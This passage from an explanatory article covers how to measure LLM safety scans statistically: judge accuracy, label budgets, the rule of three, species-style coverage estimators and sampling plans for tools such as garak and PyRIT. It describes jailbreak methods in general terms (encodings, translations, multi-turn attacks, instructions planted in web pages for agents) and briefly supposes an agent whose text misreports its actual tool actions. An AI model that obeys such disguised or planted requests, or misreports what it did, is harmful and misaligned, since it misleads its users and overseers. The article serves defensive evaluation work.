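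Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give paraphrases similar scores. This cut the average rate of changed labels by 45% to 81%, depending on the model. The improvement didn't fully extend to unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. In those styles, the larger Llama Guard's rate of changed labels fell from 58% to 37% for replies it had confidently scored as unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% for those it had confidently scored as safe.

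Models often adapt their style to the prompt, so transforming a prompt can also change the style of the reply. A request in academic language tends to get an academic answer, and a request in leetspeak may get leetspeak back. If a tool reports different failure rates for the two, the model could be behaving differently, or the judge could be scoring one style less accurately. A tester can separate these causes by having people label replies in both styles.

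### What to report, and how many labels to collect

A scan's report should describe the judge in enough detail for someone else to run it again, including its model version, instructions, temperature and threshold, and whether it received the original request. For every language or family of encodings, it should also give the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives measured against human labels, since an F1 score alone doesn't show how many harmless replies the judge flags. It should also state how many people labelled each reply, how often they agreed, and what happened to unclear cases.

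How many labels this takes depends on the precision the evaluator wants. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d* around a rate *p*, the number is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Measuring a sensitivity near 0.76 to within 10 percentage points takes about 70 harmful replies, and measuring a specificity near 0.85 to within 5 points takes about 200 harmless ones. Each stratum (a language or encoding that the evaluator reports separately) therefore needs about 270 labelled replies for a rough estimate. This is enough to compare judges or to correct a high failure rate, but not to correct a rate of 1%. Measuring the specificity to within one point would take about 4,900 harmless replies per stratum, and the corrected rate would still be very uncertain. If only 1% of replies are harmful, the evaluator would also have to search about 7,000 replies to find 70 harmful ones.

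For rare failures, it takes less work to have people read the flagged replies. In the example with 1,000 replies, the judge flags about 156. Reading them at 30 seconds each takes 78 minutes and leaves the 8 real failures. The evaluator then labels a random 200 of the 844 unflagged replies to look for missed failures. If there are none, then with 95% confidence less than about 1.5% of the unflagged replies are harmful, or at most 13. The scan therefore contains between 8 and 21 harmful replies, or 0.8% to 2.1%, and this estimate needs no assumptions about the judge's error rates.

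This takes about 356 labels per stratum. Covering plain English and five families of encodings would need about 2,100 labels, or 18 hours of reading, and more if two people read each reply. By comparison, the five-form study had 55 human labels for Chinese, h4rm3l had 122 in total, and PyRIT's 395 replies cover eight kinds of harm. An evaluator who can't label this many replies for every stratum should label a few strata in full and mark the others as unverified, especially languages that none of the labellers can read.

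## What do the tools leave untried, and can the gap be measured?

A scan contains only prompts that its tools can make, so even a perfect judge can't score replies to any others. Some omissions follow from the definition of a transformation. Testers can estimate others with the statistics that ecologists use to estimate how many species their traps missed. These statistics estimate what the same tools would find if they ran for longer, so they give no information about prompts that the tools can't produce.

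### What a transformation leaves unchanged

A transformation changes only the string. The list of requests, the number of messages, the text around the request and the route by which it reaches the model all stay the same.

| What stays fixed | A harmless case that no transformation of "Tell me how to cut down a tree" produces |
|---|---|
| The seed request | A question about digging out the stump |
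| The single message | A user asks about saws, then about leaning trunks, then about the tree by the fence |
| The surrounding context | The same question after forty pages of gardening advice |
| The channel | A web page that the model opens for a user contains the request |

Transformations increase the number of prompts without adding new requests, so a tester who applies a thousand transformations to each of 370 seeds gets 370,000 versions of the same 370 requests.

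A user can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. No single message then contains the whole request for a converter to reword or an intent check to compare with the seed.

The channel matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or a booking system. An agent reads web pages, files and the output of other programs, any of which can contain an instruction. Rewording the user's message doesn't test whether the agent obeys text that didn't come from its user.

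These factors also combine. If the form, the earlier conversation, the context and the channel each had only five options, there would be 625 ways to send each seed. A test that varies only the form would cover five of them, or 0.8%.

### Which gaps the newer parts narrow

garak's adaptive probe, with which Derczynski and colleagues wanted to cover more than a set plan can, holds a conversation and so goes beyond the single message. PyRIT can also run conversations, in which one language model plays the attacker and changes its approach after a refusal. PyRIT's audio, image and document converters change the medium, though a request has the same words when a computer reads it aloud.

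Agents are harder to cover. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compared PyRIT's features with the needs of agent testing. It found full support for multi-turn attacks and converter chains, partial support for testing tool misuse and behaviour over long tasks, and no support for tracking an agent's internal state or testing several agents together.

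PyRIT only partially supports testing for tool misuse because it checks an agent's text rather than its actions. If an agent books a contractor to fell a tree and then writes "I can't arrange that," a scorer that reads the text records a refusal. The scorer could also record compliance when an agent claims to have made a booking that it never made. To catch either error, the tester has to write extra code that connects PyRIT to the agent's records of its tool calls. PyRIT tests also simulate roles and permissions by stating in the prompt that the model lacks permission, with no real access control for the model to break.

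Multi-turn testing also depends on the attacking model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, many established models refuse to write adversarial prompts, and those that agree differ in the quality of their attacks. Two testers who run the same PyRIT attack with different attacking models may therefore get different results for the same target. The Alliance also rates converter chains as highly effective because of their "combinatorial coverage", but the number of combinations is a poor measure of coverage when so many of them are duplicates or gibberish.

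### The lag between discovery, catalogue and training

Scans always lack the newest ways of disguising a request, because someone must first discover each one, share it and turn it into code. Derczynski and colleagues cite interviews in which people who attack language models named online communities, especially on Twitter and Discord, as their main source of knowledge. Published attacks often come as research code that needs a lot of work before it runs on other models. Once someone has done that work, adding the attack to garak takes only a new probe. According to the Alliance, PyRIT likewise depends on periodic updates and user feedback to keep up with new threats.

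The older techniques have a different problem, because developers can train models on them. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) showed how quickly such training can change a score in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. Consistency training teaches a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the plain request, which it normally refuses. The copy being trained, the student, receives the disguised version.

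The researchers compared two ways of training the student. In ordinary fine-tuning, the teacher writes its refusals in advance and the student learns to reproduce them. In the on-policy method, the student writes a reply to the disguised request, and training shifts the student, at each word, towards what the teacher would have been likely to write after the plain request. Both methods used 100 requests from HarmBench with publicly available disguises. The test used 100 other requests with disguises of the same kind.

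| Harmful replies to disguised requests (%) | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 0 | 1 |

A scan that used public disguises of this kind would have found almost no weaknesses in any of the trained models. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning tends to make models memorise the surface forms in the training data. If so, a low score reflects familiarity with the disguises as well as safety. The models with on-policy training also withstood nearly all prompts from an attacker that the researchers had trained against them, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the results. But an outside evaluator usually doesn't know which disguises a commercial developer has trained on, so can't tell from a low score how the model would respond to a new one.

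### What a clean result can rule out

As before, the chance of no failure in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ if the true failure rate is *r*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives

$$r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester who sees no failures in 300 prompts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, using what statisticians call the rule of three.

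| Independent prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this still allows per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Lowering the limit by another factor of ten takes ten times as many prompts. A single failure in 300 prompts raises the limit only to about 1.6%, which is a small change when estimating a rate, but that one failure is decisive in a benchmark of things a model should never do.

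For the 370 clean results in Zhou and colleagues' noise-floor test, the rule gives 0.8%. They report 1.0% because their interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

The rule requires a random sample from a stated population, so it doesn't apply to a list compiled by hand. It also requires independent results. Broadwater's repeated-sampling test collected 100 replies to each of 90 prompts. If all 9,000 replies had been safe, the limit for other prompts would be 3.3%, based on the 90 prompts, and not 0.03%, based on the 9,000 replies. Broadwater warns that repeated replies may be correlated and that intervals which assume independence may then be too narrow. To compare temperatures, Broadwater computed intervals by resampling whole prompts instead of single replies. The estimates settled after 20 to 50 replies per prompt, so any further testing should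 probably use new prompts.

### Five forms of one request are not five requests

The same caution applies to different forms of one request, though less strongly, because their results differ more than those of identical prompts. The formula for the effective number of similar paraphrases also works for *n* prompts in groups of *m* forms per request. With a correlation of *r* between forms of the same request, it becomes

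$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

The five-form study sent each model 370 × 5 = 1,850 prompts. At a correlation of 0.5, these are equivalent to about 617 independent prompts (1,850 / 3). The last column applies the rule of three to this figure for a model with no failures.

| Correlation between forms | Independent prompts | Upper limit if nothing failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,850 | 0.16% |
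| 0.5 | 617 | 0.49% |
| 1 | 370 | 0.81% |

A tester who has seen no failures can't calculate the correlation, because the results are all the same. The cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count only the seeds.

New seeds also add more information than new forms. Doubling the test to 3,700 prompts by using ten forms per request raises the effective number from 617 to 673, and adding still more forms could never raise it above 740. Doubling the number of seeds instead raises it to 1,233. But somebody has to write each new seed, while a converter can make another form in a moment.

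### How quickly do new forms stop finding failures?

Ecologists plot the number of species found against the number of traps set. The curve rises steeply at first, then flattens as most new animals belong to species already recorded. Zhou and colleagues drew the same kind of accumulation curve for failures. For each number of forms a tester might try, they calculated the share of all failing requests that the tester would find, averaged over every possible choice of that many forms and then over the five models.

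| Forms tried | Failing requests found (%) | Added by the last form (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 53 |
| 2 | 73 | 20 |
| 3 | 85 | 12 |
| 4 | 93 | 8 |
| 5 | 100 | 7 |

The final figure is 100% by definition, because the study counted only failures that appeared in at least one of its five forms. The fifth form still added 7 percentage points, which suggests that a sixth would have revealed more failures.

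The forms also overlap. Two forms each find 53% of the failing requests but only 73% together, so about 33% fail in both. A request that failed in one form therefore had about a 62% chance (33/53) of failing in another, compared with about 11% for all requests. This corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.6, so the value of 0.5 in the table above is realistic for these forms. Leaving out one of the five forms loses 7% of the failing requests on average, so about 35% of them failed in only one form.

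The 53% figure is for a randomly chosen form. Testing only the original English wording finds between 44% and 75% of the failing requests, depending on the model.

Zhou and colleagues say that the curve describes these five forms and isn't a guideline for sampling, because the forms aren't a sample from any defined population. Yet they conclude by recommending a budget of roughly three forms. That is sensible as a minimum, but the 85% that three forms find is a share of what five similar forms found, not of everything there is to find. A sixth form such as Hindi in Latin letters could add far more than 7 points.

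### Estimating what a sample has missed

A tester can also estimate what is missing from the rarest items in a sample. The method goes back to Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). If a sample of *n* items contains *f*₁ types that appear exactly once, the chance that the next item belongs to a type not yet seen is about

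$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

A biologist who has caught many species only once can expect more surprises than one who has caught every species a dozen times.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to fuzzing. He treats each test input as a sampled animal, and the path the program takes on that input as the animal's species. In his example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on a program that reads image files. It tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 occurred once and 70 twice. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 / 63.6 million, or about one in 142,000.

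A second estimator, Chao1, gives the total number of types, including unseen ones. It uses *S*, the number of types found so far, and *f*₂, the number that appeared exactly twice:

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

For the image program, this gives 4,944 + 1,427 = 6,371 paths, so the fuzzer had apparently found 77.6% of them after 12 hours. The estimated total was too high. After a week and 973 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. By the later estimate, the fuzzer had already found about 91% of the paths after 12 hours. The error may have arisen because the estimators assume that each path keeps the same probability throughout, whereas the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths.

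The same adaptation caused a larger prediction error in another of Böhme's tests. Ten minutes into a run, an extrapolation predicted that the fuzzer would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute. It had actually executed 83.3% by then, because it suddenly made progress. Extrapolations from h4rm3l or garak's adaptive probe could be wrong for the same reason, since both also change their prompts in response to earlier results.

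### The estimators applied to a language model

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a set of transformations, and 40 produce failures. A person sorts the failures into 18 types, such as giving instructions inside a story or giving a dangerous quantity after a warning. Nine types occur once, four occur twice, two occur three times, and the other three occur four, six and seven times.

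The chance that the next prompt produces a new type of failure is about 9/1,000, or 0.9%. Chao1 gives

$$18 + 0.999 \times \frac{9^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 28$$

so about ten types remain undiscovered.

This result depends heavily on how the person sorted the failures. If four of the nine single failures were really two types that occurred twice, there would be 16 types, with five occurring once and six twice. Chao1 would then estimate 18 in total, leaving two undiscovered types instead of ten. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in a study that applied both estimators to language model outputs on various tasks. Grouping the outputs by shared words counted some paraphrases as separate types, which increased the number of types seen once and made the output seem more novel than it was.

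Word overlap fails on the tree sentences in much the same way as character similarity did. The coarser setting in that study groups sentences that overlap by at least 25%, so it would separate the tree request from its real paraphrase, "What is the right way to fell a tree?" (21%), and group the request with "Was the tree hard to cut down?" (36%).

It is also tempting to predict how many new types a longer run would find. The Good–Toulmin estimator does this for a run that is *t* times as long as the first:

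$$\hat{U}_t = -\sum_{s \ge 1} (-t)^s f_s$$

Here *f_s* is the number of types that appeared *s* times. In the example, the estimator predicts 6 new types in the next 1,000 prompts but 1,422 in the next 3,000, which is absurd. The terms alternate in sign and grow rapidly once *t* exceeds 1, so small random variations in the counts greatly change the result. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) also notes that the estimator works well until the sample doubles and can become unstable beyond that. *UCS* (2026) uses a related estimate to choose examples for a prompt, and smooths the counts to reduce the problem.

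Another use on language models is closer to safety testing. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have. In its simplest form, the estimate divides the number of meanings seen by the share of answers whose meaning occurred more than once. If ten answers have four meanings, and two of those meanings occurred only once, the estimate is 4 / 0.8 = 5 meanings. An evaluator could do the same with replies to a harmful request, to judge whether ten replies were enough to show the range of the model's behaviour.

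Software testers also use Good–Turing when no input has caused an error. Any error would then be of a new type, so the chance that the next input causes one can't exceed the chance that it produces any new type. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) presents this as a way to measure the remaining risk. But under the same assumption of random sampling, the rule of three often gives a tighter limit. For the image program, which had not crashed after 63.6 million inputs, the rule of three puts the crash rate at no more than about one in 21 million inputs, while Good–Turing puts it at no more than one in 142,000. Good–Turing is more useful for deciding whether a scan is still finding new kinds of behaviour and should continue.

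### A narrow generator looks complete

All these estimates describe only what the same generator would produce next. Böhme compares this limit to a biologist's net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh, so the catch contains no evidence of them however long the biologist fishes.

garak's lowercase buff turns each request into exactly one string. If a tester draws repeatedly from a short list of lower-case requests, every string soon appears at least twice, so *f*₁ falls to zero and so does the estimated chance of seeing a new string. The sample is complete only for those requests in lower case. A more varied paraphraser would keep producing new strings, so its sample would look less complete. A tester can therefore use the estimators to compare two runs of the same generator, but shouldn't use them to choose between generators.

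Adding a different generator is a more direct check. If the first one seems to have stopped revealing new types of failure after 1,000 prompts, the tester can send 300 prompts from another source, ideally messages that people wrote, and count the new types that appear. Several new types would show that the first estimate of completeness applied only to the first generator.

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) instead use the model's internal activity to look for gaps. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, which software labels, for example, as "Premier League football". They measure how strongly the questions in a benchmark activate each feature, compared with the average feature. Across ten benchmarks of facts, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias,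 314 features of Llama 3.1 8B, about 1%, were entirely missing. Football was among the best-covered subjects, while a feature about keeping professional boundaries in role-play was among the least covered.

An evaluator could compare a tool's prompts with real users' messages in this way, and might find that features for slang or anger are active only in the real messages. But the method can't detect a gap for which the autoencoder has no feature. Many gaps don't matter, since an automated check rated at most about a third of the Llama features as relevant to any one benchmark. The method needs access to a model's internal activity, although Bohacek and colleagues report that an autoencoder from one model can help analyse another.

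### A sampling plan

No statistic can show what a generator is unable to produce, so the tester has to decide in advance what the sample should represent. Suppose a gardening service wants to know how often its chatbot explains how to cut down a protected tree without a permit. The population could be all single messages in English, Spanish or Hindi that ask for this. This definition excludes multi-turn conversations, attached files and other languages, and the tester should list these exclusions in the report.

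The tester then divides the population into strata by language and family of form, and sets a number of prompts for each. If a stratum gets 300 prompts and every reply is clean, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the tester instead divided 1,200 prompts in proportion to use, a stratum that makes up 1% of messages would get only 12, and 12 clean replies would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

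Within each stratum, a random number generator chooses the seed, the source of the wording and the settings before anyone sees a reply. Using several sources keeps one paraphraser's style from dominating the stratum. If possible, each prompt should also come from a different seed. By the clustering formula, 300 prompts made by putting 60 seeds in five forms each would count as only 100 independent prompts if results from the same seed had a correlation of 0.5. To compare forms or measure the union rate, a tester does need to put the same seeds in several forms, and should plan that as a separate part of the test.

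The tester then checks whether each variant keeps the intent of the original request. If about 93% do, the tester has to draw about 323 to end up with 300. Replacements should come from the same stratum by the same random procedure, and the report should state how many variants were rejected in each stratum. Otherwise the strata that are hardest to translate or reword would contain only their easiest examples.

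Every test also needs controls. The original wording of each seed is the baseline, repeating some prompts gives the noise floor, and matched harmless requests show whether the model still answers ordinary questions. In the work by Han and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful replies to the disguised requests in the test set after ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions had fallen to single digits. A scan without harmless requests would have given this badly damaged model a perfect score.

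Finally, the tester should hold some transformations back from public reports and from any test that developers use to improve the model. Suppose the model fails on 1% of 300 prompts with public transformations and on 6% of 300 with held-back ones. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 8, if the prompts are independent. The model may have learned the public forms, or the held-back forms may just be harder. Choosing the held-back transformations at random makes the second explanation less likely, provided there are enough of them. A held-back set also becomes less useful each time someone tests a commercial model with it, because the provider receives the prompts.

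### Weighting by use, or looking for the worst case

The same results can produce very different headline figures. In this invented example, each stratum contains 300 prompts.

| Stratum | Share of real messages | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 3 | 1% |
| Spanish | 20% | 6 | 2% |
| Hindi, including Latin letters | 9% | 24 | 8% |
| Encoded text | 1% | 60 | 20% |

Weighted by use, the failure rate is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.72 + 0.2 percentage points, or about 2%. The worst stratum has a rate of 20%. The simple average of the four rates, 7.75%, reflects neither actual use nor the worst case, because it gives encoded text the same weight as English.

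The weighted rate is the right one for predicting how many harmful answers the service will give next month. Calculating it requires data on what people send, which the service has but an outside evaluator usually doesn't. The test can also change the weights. If people learn that encoded requests work, and the share of encoded requests rises from 1% to 10% while the English share falls by the same amount, the weighted rate rises to about 3.7%, although the model hasn't changed.

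For a benchmark of things a model must never do, the shares matter much less, because one person who finds the weak form is enough. In that case, the tester should spend part of the budget searching for weak forms and report those results separately, because the figures can differ greatly. Before training, the three models in the study by Han and colleagues failed on about a third of a fixed set of disguised requests, but they failed on an average of 97% of the test requests when facing an attacker trained separately on each model.

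Testers can also use a search to improve the sampling plan. If the search finds failures in a form the plan left out, they can add that form as a stratum in the next test and draw new prompts from it at random.
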